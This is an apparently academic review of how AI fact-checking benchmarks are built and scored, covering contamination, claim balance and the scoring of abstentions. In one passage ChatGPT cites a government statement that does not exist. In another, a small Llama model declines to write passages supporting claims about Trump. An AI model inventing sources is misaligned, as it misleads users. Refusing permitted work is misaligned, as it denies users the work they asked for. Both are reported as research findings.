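To check the automatic labels, Rothermel and colleagues recruited people who spoke the language of each claim. At least two annotators per claim read the fact-check and scored the same properties the models had scored. When the researchers sorted the integrity scores into compromised, uncertain and sound, the automatic labels matched the human ones on 199 of 204 claims (97.5%). At that rate, about 25 of each quarter's 1,000 labels would be wrong. That is a good result for an automated process, but it leaves enough errors to obscure a difference of one or two percentage points in accuracy between two models.

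The annotators were given the same fact-checks as the models, so their agreement shows that the labels follow the fact-checkers' verdicts but would not reveal a fact-checker's mistake. In the first of two rounds, the researchers also dropped annotations that differed by more than one point, which probably removed some of the hardest cases. Agreement on authenticity was only 72.8%, because people and models gave different labels to items such as staged scenes and screenshots of fake images. The annotators flagged problems with about 5.1% of the claims, mostly missing images or videos.

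Yang and colleagues combined automatic and manual checks for RealFactBench, which has about 6,000 claims. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4 Turbo first filtered out claims that were unverifiable or lacked enough evidence. Two doctoral students and a language-processing specialist then reviewed 1,000 randomly chosen claims and corrected the problems they found.

Automation makes regular updates affordable. Each quarter, Rothermel and colleagues spent about $660 on commercial models and other services, and used about 116 hours of computing on their own graphics processors to run Llama 4 Maverick. Paying people to rewrite and label 1,000 claims in dozens of languages would almost certainly cost much more.

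### Where the true claims come from

Rothermel and colleagues found a fully sound claim in only about 0.3% of the ClaimReview records. They attribute this to fact-checkers mainly picking claims that look false or misleading, since those do the most harm. They also define "sound" strictly, so a single misleading omission disqualifies a claim. PolitiFact, which checks many statements by politicians, finds a larger share true. Its page for election claims lists 209 of 2,189 as True, or nearly 10%, and 1,242 as False or Pants on Fire.

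If only 0.3% of the claims in a test were true, a model that always answered "false" would be right 99.7% of the time. To avoid this, Rothermel and colleagues had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro write about 32,000 corrected versions of compromised claims, using the explanation of what was wrong with each. For the envelope rumor, a corrected version might read, "The holes in Ventura County's ballot envelopes help election workers confirm that the envelopes are empty." The software rejected 23.1% of the new claims as ones people would not plausibly share, then scored the rest in the same way as the originals. Each corrected claim replaces its original, so the test never includes both versions. The two models wrote nearly all of the sound claims, which make up half of the finished set.

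If the corrected claims sound different from real ones, a model could pick them out by style without knowing any facts. The design reduces this risk because language models also reworded the false claims. Rothermel and colleagues checked for this effect by testing two models on 147 genuine true claims and 300 corrected ones. GPT-5.2 classified 71.4% of the genuine claims and 66.3% of the corrected ones correctly. For Gemini 3 Pro, the figures were 88.4% and 83.7%. Models relying on style should have done better on the corrected claims, but by this measure both did slightly worse, though the gaps are small enough to be chance. On another measure, which penalises large errors more heavily, GPT-5.2 did better on the corrected claims. The researchers acknowledge that a model deliberately trained to spot the style might still succeed.

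Corrected claims also differ from true rumors in that nobody spread them, which no style check would detect. The report that the United States had captured Maduro was true but sounded unbelievable, whereas a sentence about how election workers check envelopes sounds true to anyone. A model that judges by plausibility alone could therefore do well on the corrected claims and still label real news false. Fact-checks of stories that mix truth and falsehood may be a better source. *US Midterm Polls* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026), an AP report on Election Day rumors, describes a real ballot-scanning malfunction in Westchester County, New York, which gave rise to baseless theories that Democrats were suppressing Republican votes. The article supplies both a true claim that sounds like a rumor, "Ballot scanning failed in Westchester County," and a related false one.

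Some of the models used to build the set were also tested on it. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro in building the early 2026 claims and was then tested on them. A model might find claims easier to judge when it phrased them itself, or it might misinterpret fact-checks in the same way as the other models used to build the set. But the models were given the fact-check only when building the set, not when taking the test. Claude Opus 4.6, which had the smallest average error on the early 2026 claims, was not used to build the set, although the related model Claude Sonnet 4.5 was.

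To see how much the choice of builder matters, Rothermel and colleagues remade 689 claims with Gemini models in place of GPT-5.2 and other builders. The labels hardly changed, but the same four models labelled both versions. Stable labels also don't rule out that a model does better on claims it worded itself. A direct test would give GPT-5.2 and Gemini both versions of each claim and compare how well each model does on the two.

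### Which political claims get in

Few test sets report how much of their content is political. Rothermel and colleagues give no figure, and Yang and colleagues list politics among their subjects without a percentage. In the International Fact-Checking Network's 2025 survey, 19% of the 137 organisations that answered checked mostly political content, 24.1% mostly nonpolitical falsehoods, and 56.9% both in about equal parts. A broad collection of their work might therefore be near half political, but this is a rough estimate because some organisations publish far more than others. The share about any one country's politics will be much smaller. English claims make up 39% of VeriTaS, or about 390 per quarter, and they include health scares and claims from India or Nigeria as well as American politics. A researcher who wants a few hundred new US election rumors would have to collect them separately.

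A test's coverage also depends on which claims fact-checkers choose. They tend to pick claims that are spreading widely, could do harm and can be settled with evidence, so a test contains few obscure rumors and few unresolvable ones. Ryan (2026), in *2026 census*, counted 61 American fact-checking projects at the end of 2025, down from 65 a year earlier. The Washington Post had dropped its Fact Checker column, and the fact-check section of The Dispatch, a conservative site, had published almost nothing since October. Tests that draw on the remaining projects will reflect the priorities of fewer newsrooms.

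Balance between the parties matters because a model may be politically biased. If most of the false claims in a test attack Democrats, a model that tends to reject such attacks would score well without using any evidence, and a model with the opposite bias would score badly. Fact-checkers cover enough false or misleading claims about both parties to avoid this. In the last week of October 2026, PolitiFact rated misleading attacks on Democrats Abdul El-Sayed and Kathy Castor and on Republicans Ashley Moody and Ashley Hinson. On November 4, Lead Stories debunked an invented statement in which Ken Paxton, the Republican who had just lost the Texas Senate race, refused to accept the result as fair.

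A test with equal numbers of Democratic and Republican items is still unbalanced if one party's items are easier. Donald Trump's description of El-Sayed as "a jihadist Muslim Brotherhood member" was rated Pants on Fire, while the ad about Moody distorted a real vote. Researchers would do better to match items by rating and type of claim as well as by party. They also have to decide what makes an item "Democratic" or "Republican", since the speaker, the target and the people who spread a rumor may belong to different parties. AP checked a rumor that voting machines were switching votes from Democrats to Republicans. That rumor accuses no named politician and could suit anyone who wants to cast doubt on an election.

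### Verdicts that come late or change

A rumor can enter this kind of test only after someone has checked it. That can happen quickly when the speaker is the president. On June 7, 2026, Trump said on television that California's slow ballot count meant "they're cheating", and *Trump wrong that California ballot count pace equals fraud* (Sherman, 2026) rated the claim Pants on Fire the next day. A story from a small account may circulate for weeks before a fact-checker notices it, if one ever does. Quarterly updates add to the delay. The tests therefore leave out the first hours of a rumor, when people may be most likely to ask a chatbot about it and the least evidence is available.

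The correct answer can change during those hours. On the morning of November 2, 2026, the day before the midterms, the US Justice Department was asking an appeals court for an order that could have affected disputed California ballots. 50501 Vets Election Watch's *Rumor Control*, a volunteer site that is not an accredited fact-checker, rated the rumor that a court had thrown out California ballots "Likely false", since no court had done so. The dispute reached the Supreme Court that day. By late evening, the court had refused to stop the count of about 20,000 disputed ballots, according to America 2.0's *Election 2026* (2026), a newsletter's live tracker. If the court had ruled the other way, the rumor could have become true within the day.

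Fact-checkers also correct or update their articles. Rothermel and colleagues download each ClaimReview record again from the publisher's site and prefer that copy, which is likely to be the most recent. If a rating changed after the download, the label in the test would be outdated. For fast-moving stories, researchers can put the date into the claim. "By the morning of November 2, 2026, a court had thrown out California ballots" stays false whatever a court decided later that day. Researchers can also save a copy of the fact-check with each label and recheck the live page before every round of testing.

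## New claims that older knowledge already settles

On November 20, 2025, a Facebook page posted a story that Barron Trump, the US president's youngest son, had announced a run for the Senate at a gala in Palm Beach. Lead Stories checked the rumor two days later and found it false. The rumor is newer than the training data of GPT-5.2, whose stated cutoff is August 2025. But Barron Trump was born on March 20, 2006, and the US Constitution requires senators to be at least 30. He will be 22 for most of 2028, so a model that has never seen the rumor can tell that something is wrong with it.

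The two old facts show only that he could not take a seat, since people can announce campaigns for offices they are not eligible to hold. Lead Stories therefore also looked for evidence of the announcement. The post had said that the hashtag #Barron2028 was trending worldwide, but a search on X found four posts with it since his 19th birthday, none about the Senate. A Google News search found no reports of the announcement. A model with an August cutoff could not have learned these results in training.

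Older facts help less with some other rumors about the Trumps. In June 2025, a TikTok post claimed that the military had drafted Barron Trump. Lead Stories noted that the United States has not drafted anyone for more than half a century. A model can learn that from its training data, but rejecting the claim on that basis requires assuming that Congress did not bring back the draft after the model's cutoff. In May 2026, a fake post attributed to Donald Trump said he was close to deciding whether to run again in 2028. The 22nd Amendment limits presidents to two terms, but Trump had already suggested a third, so the rule is weak evidence about whether he wrote the post. Lead Stories did not find the post on his Truth Social account.

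Older facts could not settle the March 2026 rumor that Barron Trump bought $30 million of oil two days before the war with Iran began. Lead Stories rejected it because the claim cited no source and no credible outlet had reported the purchase. In a closed-book test, a model can infer the answer about the Senate run from older facts, but for the oil purchase it can only guess or answer that it cannot tell.

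### Measuring how much evidence a model already has

He and colleagues tried to find out how many new claims are like the Senate rumor, which is one of the 901 in their set, ClaimReview2025Q4. All 901 are English claims from accredited fact-checkers in late 2025. The researchers relied on the overlap between the evidence in a model's fact-check, written from memory, and the evidence in the human one. If E is the set of evidence from the human article and Ẽ the set from the model's article, the score is

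s(Ẽ, E) = (1/|E|) · max Σᵢ Σⱼ f(ẽᵢ, eⱼ) · X(ẽᵢ, eⱼ)

Here |E| is the number of pieces of human evidence, and f is the similarity between one piece from the model and one from the human. X is 1 if the algorithm pairs the two pieces and 0 otherwise. The algorithm uses each piece in at most one pair and chooses the pairs that give the highest total similarity.

Suppose the human article on the Senate rumor contains four pieces of evidence: the birth date, the age rule, the hashtag search and the news search. A model states the first two almost exactly, so each gets a similarity of 0.9. It adds that no credible outlet has reported an announcement, which resembles the news search with a similarity of 0.7. Nothing in its answer matches the hashtag search, so the score is (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.7 + 0) / 4 = 0.625. Without the sentence about news outlets, the score would be 0.45. But the model cannot know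 what outlets reported after its cutoff, so a stock phrase can raise the score as much as real knowledge does.

He and colleagues measured similarity in three ways. METEOR, an older measure, compares wording. The other two use small models from Google and Alibaba to turn each piece of text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compare the lists. The researchers flagged a claim for a model if it scored at least 0.25 on METEOR and at least 0.6 on both meaning-based measures. They chose the 0.6 threshold by having two people with postgraduate training in journalism or fact-checking judge 180 of the claims. The two agreed with each other on 97.8% of them. At 0.6, Google's model agreed with their judgements on 75.6% of the claims and Alibaba's on 82.2%. Each meaning-based measure alone is therefore wrong on about one claim in four or five, and perhaps slightly more on the rest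 of the set, because the threshold was chosen to suit these 180.

A bigger problem with METEOR is that its scores don't reliably show whether two sets of evidence agree. In *AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023), which supplied the 491 older claims, pairs of annotators researched the same claims separately. Their evidence scored only 0.22 on average when compared, below the 0.25 that counts here as a sign of prior knowledge. In a later competition on the same data, *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (2024) found almost no correlation (0.005) between METEOR scores and human ratings of how much of the reference evidence a system had covered. One system's evidence contradicted the reference by giving different numbers but still scored highly because the wording was similar. The next year's competition replaced METEOR with a language model that breaks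 the reference evidence into single facts and checks how many the system found (*Team HUMANE at AVeriTeC 2025*, 2025).

Dividing by the number of human pieces was meant to stop models from scoring higher by writing more, but it only partly works because a longer article offers more candidates for each match. In the 2024 competition, adding two extra copies of every question raised a basic system's evidence score by 2 points.

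### What the flagged claims do to the scores

For each model, the table gives the share of the 901 claims that He and colleagues flagged, then the model's results on flagged and unflagged claims. Macro-F1 averages performance over the answer categories (here supported, refuted and not enough evidence), so rare categories count as much as common ones.

| Model | Stated cutoff | Claims flagged | Accuracy: flagged / unflagged | Macro-F1: flagged / unflagged |
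|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | August 2025 | 17.09% | 61.04% / 52.88% | 57.68% / 52.81% |
| GPT-4o mini | October 2023 | 22.97% | 65.22% / 55.62% | 56.41% / 46.82% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | January 2025 | 22.86% | 71.36% / 60.86% | 61.07% / 52.50% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | January 2025 | 20.09% | 74.59% / 66.81% | 61.22% / 49.88% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | unknown | 20.31% | 57.92% / 52.92% | 54.79% / 52.57% |
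| Qwen3.5-122B | unknown | 29.30% | 74.62% / 63.74% | 57.48% / 47.16% |

Every model did worse on the unflagged claims, by 5.00 to 10.88 points in accuracy and by up to 11.34 points in Macro-F1. The accuracy drops for GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 were not statistically significant. Because flagged claims are a minority, they inflate a model's overall accuracy by only 1.0 to 3.2 points (its share of flagged claims multiplied by its accuracy gap). That could change the order of two models with close scores, but it would not make a weak model look strong.

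The models ranked in nearly the same order on flagged and unflagged claims by accuracy, but not by Macro-F1. Gemini 3.0 Flash had the highest Macro-F1 on flagged claims and GPT-5.2 had the highest on unflagged ones, though the top three models on unflagged claims were within about 0.3 points of each other. Each model also had its own list of flagged claims, so each ranking compares models on partly different claims.

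To test every model on the same claims, He and colleagues kept only the 154 that no measure had flagged for any model. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the best Macro-F1 on these, 55.93%, and GPT-4o mini the worst, 39.14%. The verdict on 105 of the 154 is "refuted", so a program that always gave that answer would be right 68.2% of the time. The most accurate of the six models, Gemini 3.0 Flash, was right 63.64% of the time. The same program would score 66% on the AVeriTeC sample in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026). Its Macro-F1 on the 154 claims would be only 27%, which is why the researchers rely on Macro-F1 here. But only 19 of the claims are "supported", and they determine a third of the score, so a few lucky answers could reorder the models. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored slightly higher on the 154 claims than on its own flagged ones, which is odd if the filter removed the claims that its training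 had made easy.

He and colleagues also looked closely at four claims that reached all the thresholds for all six models. One is the Senate rumor. The others are that Ronald Reagan signed a law in 1986 requiring emergency rooms to treat people regardless of immigration status, that an English town cancelled its New Year's Eve fireworks so a walrus could sleep, and that UK residents over 60 can get a lifetime exemption from the TV licence fee. The law and walrus claims are about older events; the walrus came ashore in Scarborough in 2022. Dating claims by the event would have removed both from the test, but not the Senate rumor, which is about a supposed event in November 2025. Four hand-picked cases can't show how many flagged claims are about older events that fact-checkers reached late and how many are new rumors that old facts can settle.

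### Are the flagged claims just easier?

Anyone with a search engine can quickly confirm that Reagan signed the emergency-room law, but even a professional may find nothing about a private oil purchase. The models might therefore have done better on flagged claims because those claims are easier to check, regardless of what the models knew beforehand.

He and colleagues took both groups from the same sources and months, and compared the claims' wording using the same kind of numerical representation they used for evidence. Average similarity was 88.2% within the flagged group, 89.9% within the unflagged group and 87.9% between the groups. This is good evidence that the groups have similar topics and style, but not that they are equally difficult. The Senate rumor and the oil rumor are both short claims about Barron Trump, but only the Senate rumor can be checked against his birth date.

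The accuracy figures also come from models running inside DEFAME, a fact-checking program that lets the model search Google for pages and images and reads the top three results for each query. These searches can turn up the published verdict, which is a separate kind of leakage, so the comparison does not show that stored knowledge supplied the answers. He and colleagues suggest that stored knowledge helps a model choose where to look. Qwen3.5 switched to a different aspect of the topic 0.89 times per flagged claim and 1.24 times per unflagged claim, while Gemini 3.0 Pro did so 1.22 and 1.54 times. Their explanation is plausible, but the models would also switch less often if the flagged claims were easier. Scoring the verdicts in the articles that the models wrote from memory would have been a more direct test.

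An earlier study, *Hypothetical Documents or Knowledge Leakage?* (Yoon, Jung and colleagues, 2025), has the same weakness. It examined systems in which a model writes an imaginary document about a claim and then uses it as a search query. A claim counted as matched if the reference evidence implied at least one sentence in the document. On claims about Wikipedia facts, using GPT-4o mini, the top five results contained 40.5% of the reference evidence for matched claims and 23.8% for unmatched ones. A plain search found 31% over all the claims. The researchers took this as a sign that the method helps only when the model already knows the evidence. But evidence on the unmatched claims may be harder to find by any method, so a fair baseline would be the plain search's result on those claims alone.

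*LiveBrowseComp* (2026), a test of web research on recent facts, controls for difficulty by giving the questions to people. Human searchers solved 31% of its questions and 30% of those in BrowseComp, an older test. Models with search scored 51% to 77% on the older test but only 28% to 43% on the new one. Since people found the two tests about equally hard, the models probably scored lower on the new one because they had less useful stored knowledge to draw on. Researchers could control for the difficulty of rumors in the same way, by having people check a sample of flagged and unflagged claims. They could also compare models on the same claim, since a claim can be flagged for Qwen3.5 and not for GPT-5.2. If the flag matters, a model should have an advantage specifically on claims for which its own memory contains the evidence.

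The flags are hard to interpret for GPT-4o mini. Its training data ends almost two years before GPT-5.2's, yet it had more flagged claims (22.97% against 17.09%). Most of that gap comes from METEOR, which flagged 32.52% of the claims for GPT-4o mini and 22.31% for GPT-5.2. Alibaba's measure flagged slightly more for GPT-5.2. GPT-4o mini may just phrase things more like a fact-checker. It may also have benefited from extracting the evidence from its own articles. When He and colleagues repeated the extraction with GPT-5 Nano, the average scores moved by less than 2.5 points, but they did this for only three of the six models, which did not include GPT-4o mini.

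GPT-4o mini's result supports one part of their argument. A model with a cutoff of October 2023 is very unlikely to have read fact-checks from late 2025, so its matches must come from older facts or from phrases that would suit many fact-checks. Qwen3.5 had the most flagged claims, but there may be a simpler explanation for them. Its cutoff is unknown, and its training data may include pages from the last months of 2025.

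### Rumors built from old templates

A model can also recognize a new rumor as a variant of an old one. In December 2025, Lead Stories listed versions of an invented story about a tweet saying "you need to shut up". The people named in them included Jasmine Crockett, a Democratic congresswoman; John Kennedy, a Republican senator; and the actor Adam Sandler. *Facebook's News Slop Economy*, from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, describes a network of 340 Facebook pages, run mainly from Vietnam, that reuses stories this way, sometimes for politicians of opposing parties. On the network's Canadian news pages, 54% of the stories were false or unsupported.

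The Senate rumor also came from a Vietnamese operation of this kind. A month before the rumor appeared, *Prebunk* had published a guide to spotting such stories (Duke, 2025). A model trained on that guide might reject the Senate story for its style, without using Barron Trump's age.

Election rumors also follow templates. Nieman Lab's *What Makes an Election Rumor Go Viral?* explains that people often fit new events to familiar elements such as discarded ballots and rigged machines. In Scientific American, University of Washington researchers who track election rumors add that knowing these patterns makes rumors more predictable. In their example, people attach photos or videos to the existing story that non-citizens vote in large numbers.

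Recognising a template is less reliable than applying the age rule, because real events can fit templates. A model that rejected every story about failing ballot machines would have been wrong about the scanning malfunction in Westchester County in November 2026. The evidence-overlap score may also fail to flag claims where a template learned in training helped the model, because the model can call a story false for sounding like spam without producing any of the fact-checker's evidence.

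Changing the name in the rumor can show whether a model relied on the age rule or on the template. If the Senate rumor were about Donald Trump Jr., who is well over 30, the age rule would no longer count against it. A model that had relied on the rule should then become less sure that the story is false, while one that had relied on the template would answer as before.

### A flaw in the test or a skill worth measuring

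He and colleagues call the flagged claims "potentially contaminated". They argue that fact-checking systems are mainly for emerging events, for which there may be little public evidence, so a test should measure how well a system finds and weighs new evidence. A claim about a 1986 law is a poor test of that. The same problem arises outside fact-checking. *LiveBrowseComp* reports that one model, without a search tool, answered 44.5% of the questions in a version of BrowseComp when given four attempts at each. A high score on such a test can reflect broad knowledge as much as good searching.

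In *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval*, Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues (2026) treat the same ability as something to measure and improve. They point out that searching takes time and can bring in irrelevant or misleading pages, and they compare 18 ways of estimating from a model alone whether a claim is true. On this view, a model that rejects the Senate rumor because of Barron Trump's age is doing what Lead Stories did and should not lose marks for it. Its answer would also be useful to someone who asks a chatbot about the rumor.

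Some evidence suggests that old knowledge can help models judge new claims. *Matter-of-Fact* (2025) tested how well models judge whether claims from materials science papers are feasible, and found almost the same accuracy for papers from before and after each model's cutoff. It also notes that the most important results are often surprising, so earlier knowledge leads to the wrong judgment. The capture of Maduro was a similar surprise in politics.

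The second view is more convincing for closed-book tests. If researchers removed every claim that old facts can settle, a model could get the rest right only by guessing or by recognising a template. It would be better to keep those claims and report them separately, which GPT-4o mini's "general knowledge" answers made possible in the study by Guo and colleagues. The objection of He and colleagues is stronger for search-enabled tests, because including claims that need no new evidence makes the score a poorer measure of research.

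Sorting the claims takes human work. The reviewers for *LiveBrowseComp* looked for an older page to replace each recent page that a question depended on, and they dropped the question if they could replace every recent page. That rule would keep the Senate rumor, because no older page could replace the hashtag search. For rumors, it makes more sense to ask whether the older pages alone would be enough for the verdict, and to have two people decide separately.

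A correct verdict also doesn't prove that the model reasoned from facts. Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos asked ChatGPT about a claim that a cup of dandelion greens provides 535% of the recommended daily vitamin K. ChatGPT correctly answered that the evidence supports the claim, but cited a US Department of Agriculture statement that does not exist. To measure reasoning from old facts, researchers have to check both the model's verdict and the facts it cites.

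## Scoring answers when the model cannot know

When a model in a closed-book test is given a claim like the rumor about Barron Trump's oil purchase, it can judge the claim by how plausible it sounds, default to answering "false", or *abstain* by answering, for example, "unclear" or "I cannot know this". Researchers have to decide how much credit each answer earns, and their decision can change which model scores highest.

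### Plausibility, disbelief and abstention

Judging claims by plausibility works a little better than guessing. Guo and colleagues had GPT-4o mini rate how believable claims were, and true claims averaged 4.03 out of 7 while false ones averaged 3.25. Given a random true claim and a random false one, the model rated the true one higher about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It gave these ratings in the roles of 50 simulated US adults, so it might have answered differently without a role.

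The same experiment shows that a prompt can easily push a model towards blanket disbelief. Guo and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash their briefing on persuasion tactics. Among claims for which the model reported no factual basis, its ratings of true claims fell from 5.26 to 4.82 but its ratings of false ones did not fall, so the gap halved from 0.88 points to 0.44. Adding an explanation that persuasive wording does not make a claim false widened the gap to 1.96. A test prompt that warns a model about misinformation may therefore cause some of the disbelief that the test records.

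Not every model leans towards "false". *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports* (2025) found that GPT and GLM models judged true claims more accurately than false ones. This matched the paper's prediction, which was based on the idea that true statements are more likely to appear in training data. That advantage should disappear for a post-cutoff rumor, since neither the true version nor the false one was in the training data.

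Models also differ widely in how often they abstain. In *(Fact) Check Your Bias* (2025), Llama 3.1 answered "Not Enough Evidence" to nearly half of the claims when it had no documents to read. The same paper cites an earlier study in which ChatGPT 3.5 withheld a verdict on only 1% to 8% of claims. The two studies used different claims and prompts, so the true difference between the models may be somewhat smaller. Models can also abstain for reasons other than ignorance. When the researchers asked the smallest Llama 3.1 model to write a passage supporting claims about Trump, it replied that it could not, which looks more like caution about politics than a lack of information.

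### Why false rumors reward disbelief

If every rumor in a test is false, a program that always answers "false" gets a perfect score. Fontana, Corso and colleagues (2025) came close to this with their 2024 sample in *Evaluating open-source Large Language Models for automated fact-checking*. They collected 60,000 fact-checked claims in English, 90% of them false, and drew 25 true and 25 false ones for each year from 2013 to 2023. For 2024 they wanted a larger sample of claims newer than their models, so they took 500, but could find only 30 true ones.

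On those 500 claims, always answering "false" is right 470 times, an accuracy of 94%. *Balanced accuracy* removes this advantage by averaging two percentages:

balanced accuracy = (share of true claims called true + share of false claims called false) / 2

The program judges all of the false claims correctly and none of the true ones, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as a coin flip. A model that judges 80% of each kind correctly has a balanced accuracy of 80%, but its plain accuracy is 14 points lower than the program's.

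Fontana and colleagues tested Llama 3 and Mixtral, which are now old models, and reported separate F1 scores for true and false claims. For true claims, F1 is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of true claims the model called true, FP the number of false claims it called true, and FN the number of true claims it called false. For claims from 2024, F1 was lower on true claims and higher on false claims than it was for earlier claims. The models seem to have been more inclined to disbelieve unfamiliar news.

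The change in the mix of claims could produce the same pattern by itself. A model that is right on 80% of true claims and 80% of false ones in every year would have F1 scores of 80% for both on the 275 true and 275 false claims from 2013 to 2023. On the 2024 sample, it would call 24 of the 30 true claims true, along with 94 of the 470 false ones. Its F1 would drop to 32% on true claims and rise to 88% on false ones, while its balanced accuracy stayed at 80%. Fontana and colleagues name the imbalance as a likely reason for the gap between true and false claims, so their result is weak evidence that newness made the models more likely to call claims false. Even balanced accuracy would be imprecise on the 2024 sample, because each of the 30 true claims moves it by 1.7 points.

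The scoring also treated uncertainty as disbelief. The models scored each claim from 0 to 100, and Fontana and colleagues counted 50 or lower as "false". An uncertain model that answered 50 was therefore marked as having called the claim false, which was the correct label for 94% of the 2024 claims. The researchers also grouped "unproven" and partly true claims with the false ones, which further favors models that tend to disbelieve claims.

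### Squared error on sound and compromised claims

Half of the claims in VeriTaS are sound and half are compromised, so a model that rates every claim as compromised cannot score well. In the closed-book test, Rothermel and colleagues had eight models rate the claims from the first quarter of 2026 on the integrity scale from −1 (compromised) to 1 (sound). The penalty for each claim is the squared difference between the model's rating and the label. If a claim's label is 1, the penalty is (−1 − 1)² = 4 for a rating of −1, 1 for a rating of 0, and 0.11 for a rating of 2/3.

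The table gives the average penalty for four of the models and the approximate results of two programs that always give the same answer. To calculate accuracy, Rothermel and colleagues sorted the scores into three categories: compromised, uncertain and sound.

| | Error on sound claims | Error on compromised claims | Overall error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.210 | 0.049 | 0.636 | 81.1% |
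| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.097 | 0.167 | 0.632 | 81.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.179 | 0.240 | 0.701 | 42.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.572 | 0.337 | 0.453 | 62.2% |
| Always −1 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 50% |
| Always 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0% |

All eight models made larger errors on sound claims than on compromised ones. All but Claude Opus 4.6 had an error above 1 on the sound claims, so they would have done better there by always answering 0. Gemini 3.1 Pro's error of 1.210 is what a model would get if it called 30% of the sound claims definitely compromised and scored the rest perfectly. Its error on compromised claims is equivalent to calling about one in 80 definitely sound and scoring the rest perfectly. On a test of only false rumors, Gemini 3.1 Pro would have looked nearly perfect and clearly better than Claude Opus 4.6.

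The corrected claims keep the original image or video, so a model that has learned what hoaxes look like may reject them, which may explain part of this lean. The effect is probably small, since GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro were only slightly more accurate on genuine true claims than on corrected ones.

Accuracy and squared error rank the models differently because they score uncertain answers differently. Suppose a model assigns a 40% probability to a claim being sound. If it answers −1, its squared error is 4 when the claim is sound and 0 otherwise, an average of 1.6. For a probability p that the claim is sound, the answer with the lowest average squared error is 2p − 1, which here is −0.2, with an average of 0.96. But −0.2 falls in the uncertain middle of the scale, where almost no labels lie, so it almost always counts as wrong under accuracy, while −1 would be right 60% of the time.

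This probably explains how GPT-5.2 could be right less often than a coin flip and still have a lower squared error than a program that always answers 0. It also explains why Gemini 3.1 Pro is 19 points more accurate than Claude Opus 4.6 but has a higher squared error. If the penalty is the plain difference instead of its square, Gemini has the lower error, 0.412 to 0.471, because a complete reversal is then penalized only twice as much as answering 0. Squared error seems the best of the three measures for rumors that a model cannot know about, because a confident mistake about breaking news can do more harm than an admission of doubt. Rothermel and colleagues chose it as their main measure for similar reasons.

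### Three ways to score an abstention

Many tests accept only "true", "false" or a refusal, and researchers can count refusals as wrong, leave them out, or count them as correct. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* shows how much this choice matters. It reports that GPT-4o had an accuracy of 73.31% but declined to classify 43% of the claims. Since that left only 57% answered, the accuracy figure must leave out refusals. Llama 3.1 8B declined 10.36% and had an accuracy of 62.73%. If that figure also leaves out refusals, readers can calculate both models' scores under the other two methods.

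| How a refusal counts | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 73.3% | 62.7% |
| Wrong | 41.8% | 56.2% |
| Correct | 84.8% | 66.6% |
| Half a point | 63.3% | 61.4% |

Counting refusals as wrong turns GPT-4o's 11-point lead into a 14-point deficit. This rule makes sense when the model could have found the answer, for example with a search tool. But in a closed-book test on the oil rumor, "I cannot know this" is the most accurate answer possible, and the rule scores it lower than random guessing.

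If refusals are left out of the score, a model could answer only the easiest claim and score 100%, so the score means little without the share of claims answered. Models are also compared on different claims, since each may refuse different ones. If refusals count as correct, a program that refuses every time gets full marks. Giving half a point for each refusal matches what a coin flip would earn on average, so a model gains nothing by guessing blindly.

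Researchers can also give a refusal 0 points, a correct answer 1 point, and a wrong answer a penalty of k points. Answering then raises the expected score only if the model's confidence is above k / (1 + k). With k = 1 the threshold is 50%. If a question has two possible answers, the model always has at least 50% confidence in one of them, so it never has a reason to abstain. With k = 3 the threshold is 75%, which is also the threshold in VeriTaS for a model that can answer only −1, 0 or 1. The prompt should state whichever rule the researchers choose. Otherwise the test partly measures how willing each model is to guess by default.

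### Correct answers that change with the evidence

All of these rules give every refusal the same credit, although "unclear" is a good answer to some claims and a poor one to others. *LiveFact* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by making the correct answer depend on the evidence available at the time. In this open-book test, the model reads a short description of the people and organisations involved, along with search results from before a given date, and then answers "real", "fake" or "ambiguous".

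For the first edition, Xu and colleagues collected 737 world news events from November 2025 and 25,064 search results about them, keeping only the title, source and date of each page. OpenAI's o4-mini then wrote 4,392 claims, split about equally between real, fake and ambiguous. One event was the delayed return of three Chinese astronauts whose capsule had been damaged by space debris. The real claim describes the damage and the plan to send a replacement craft. The fake one describes an invented leak about oxygen running low. The ambiguous claim is that China timed a docking to coincide with state television news, a motive no outsider could confirm.

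Xu and colleagues reviewed every claim at least three times. They decided whether a person could judge it from the search results available three days before the event's headline date, on that date, and three days after. If a person could not, the correct answer at that point is "ambiguous", even if the claim later proved real or fake. Of the 4,392 claims, 3,698 are ambiguous three days before the headline date, 1,598 on the date, and 1,489 three days after.

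They also scored the answers against each claim's final label, regardless of what evidence was available at the time. If a claim was later confirmed, answering "ambiguous" three days before the confirmation is correct under the evidence-based label but wrong under the final one. The table compares five of the 18 models with a program that always answers "ambiguous".

| | Accuracy 3 days before, final label | Accuracy 3 days before, evidence-based label | Macro-F1 3 days before, evidence-based label | Accuracy 3 days after, evidence-based label |
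|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 47.63% | 80.71% | 64.15% | 77.30% |
| Qwen3-235B | 52.25% | 66.67% | 54.47% | 81.99% |
| Qwen3-32B | 45.20% | 82.81% | 60.94% | 71.86% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.69% | 78.69% | 60.26% | 50.09% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.90% | 23.70% | 33.50% | 69.44% |
| Always "ambiguous" | 33.54% | 84.20% | 30.47% | 33.90% |

Three days before the event, GPT-5.2 and Llama 3.3 70B score about equally well against the final label, but 57 points apart against the evidence-based label. Llama 3.3 70B kept answering "real" or "fake" when it had almost no evidence. In a repeat with 4,222 claims from December 2025, it did about as badly, scoring 22.55%.

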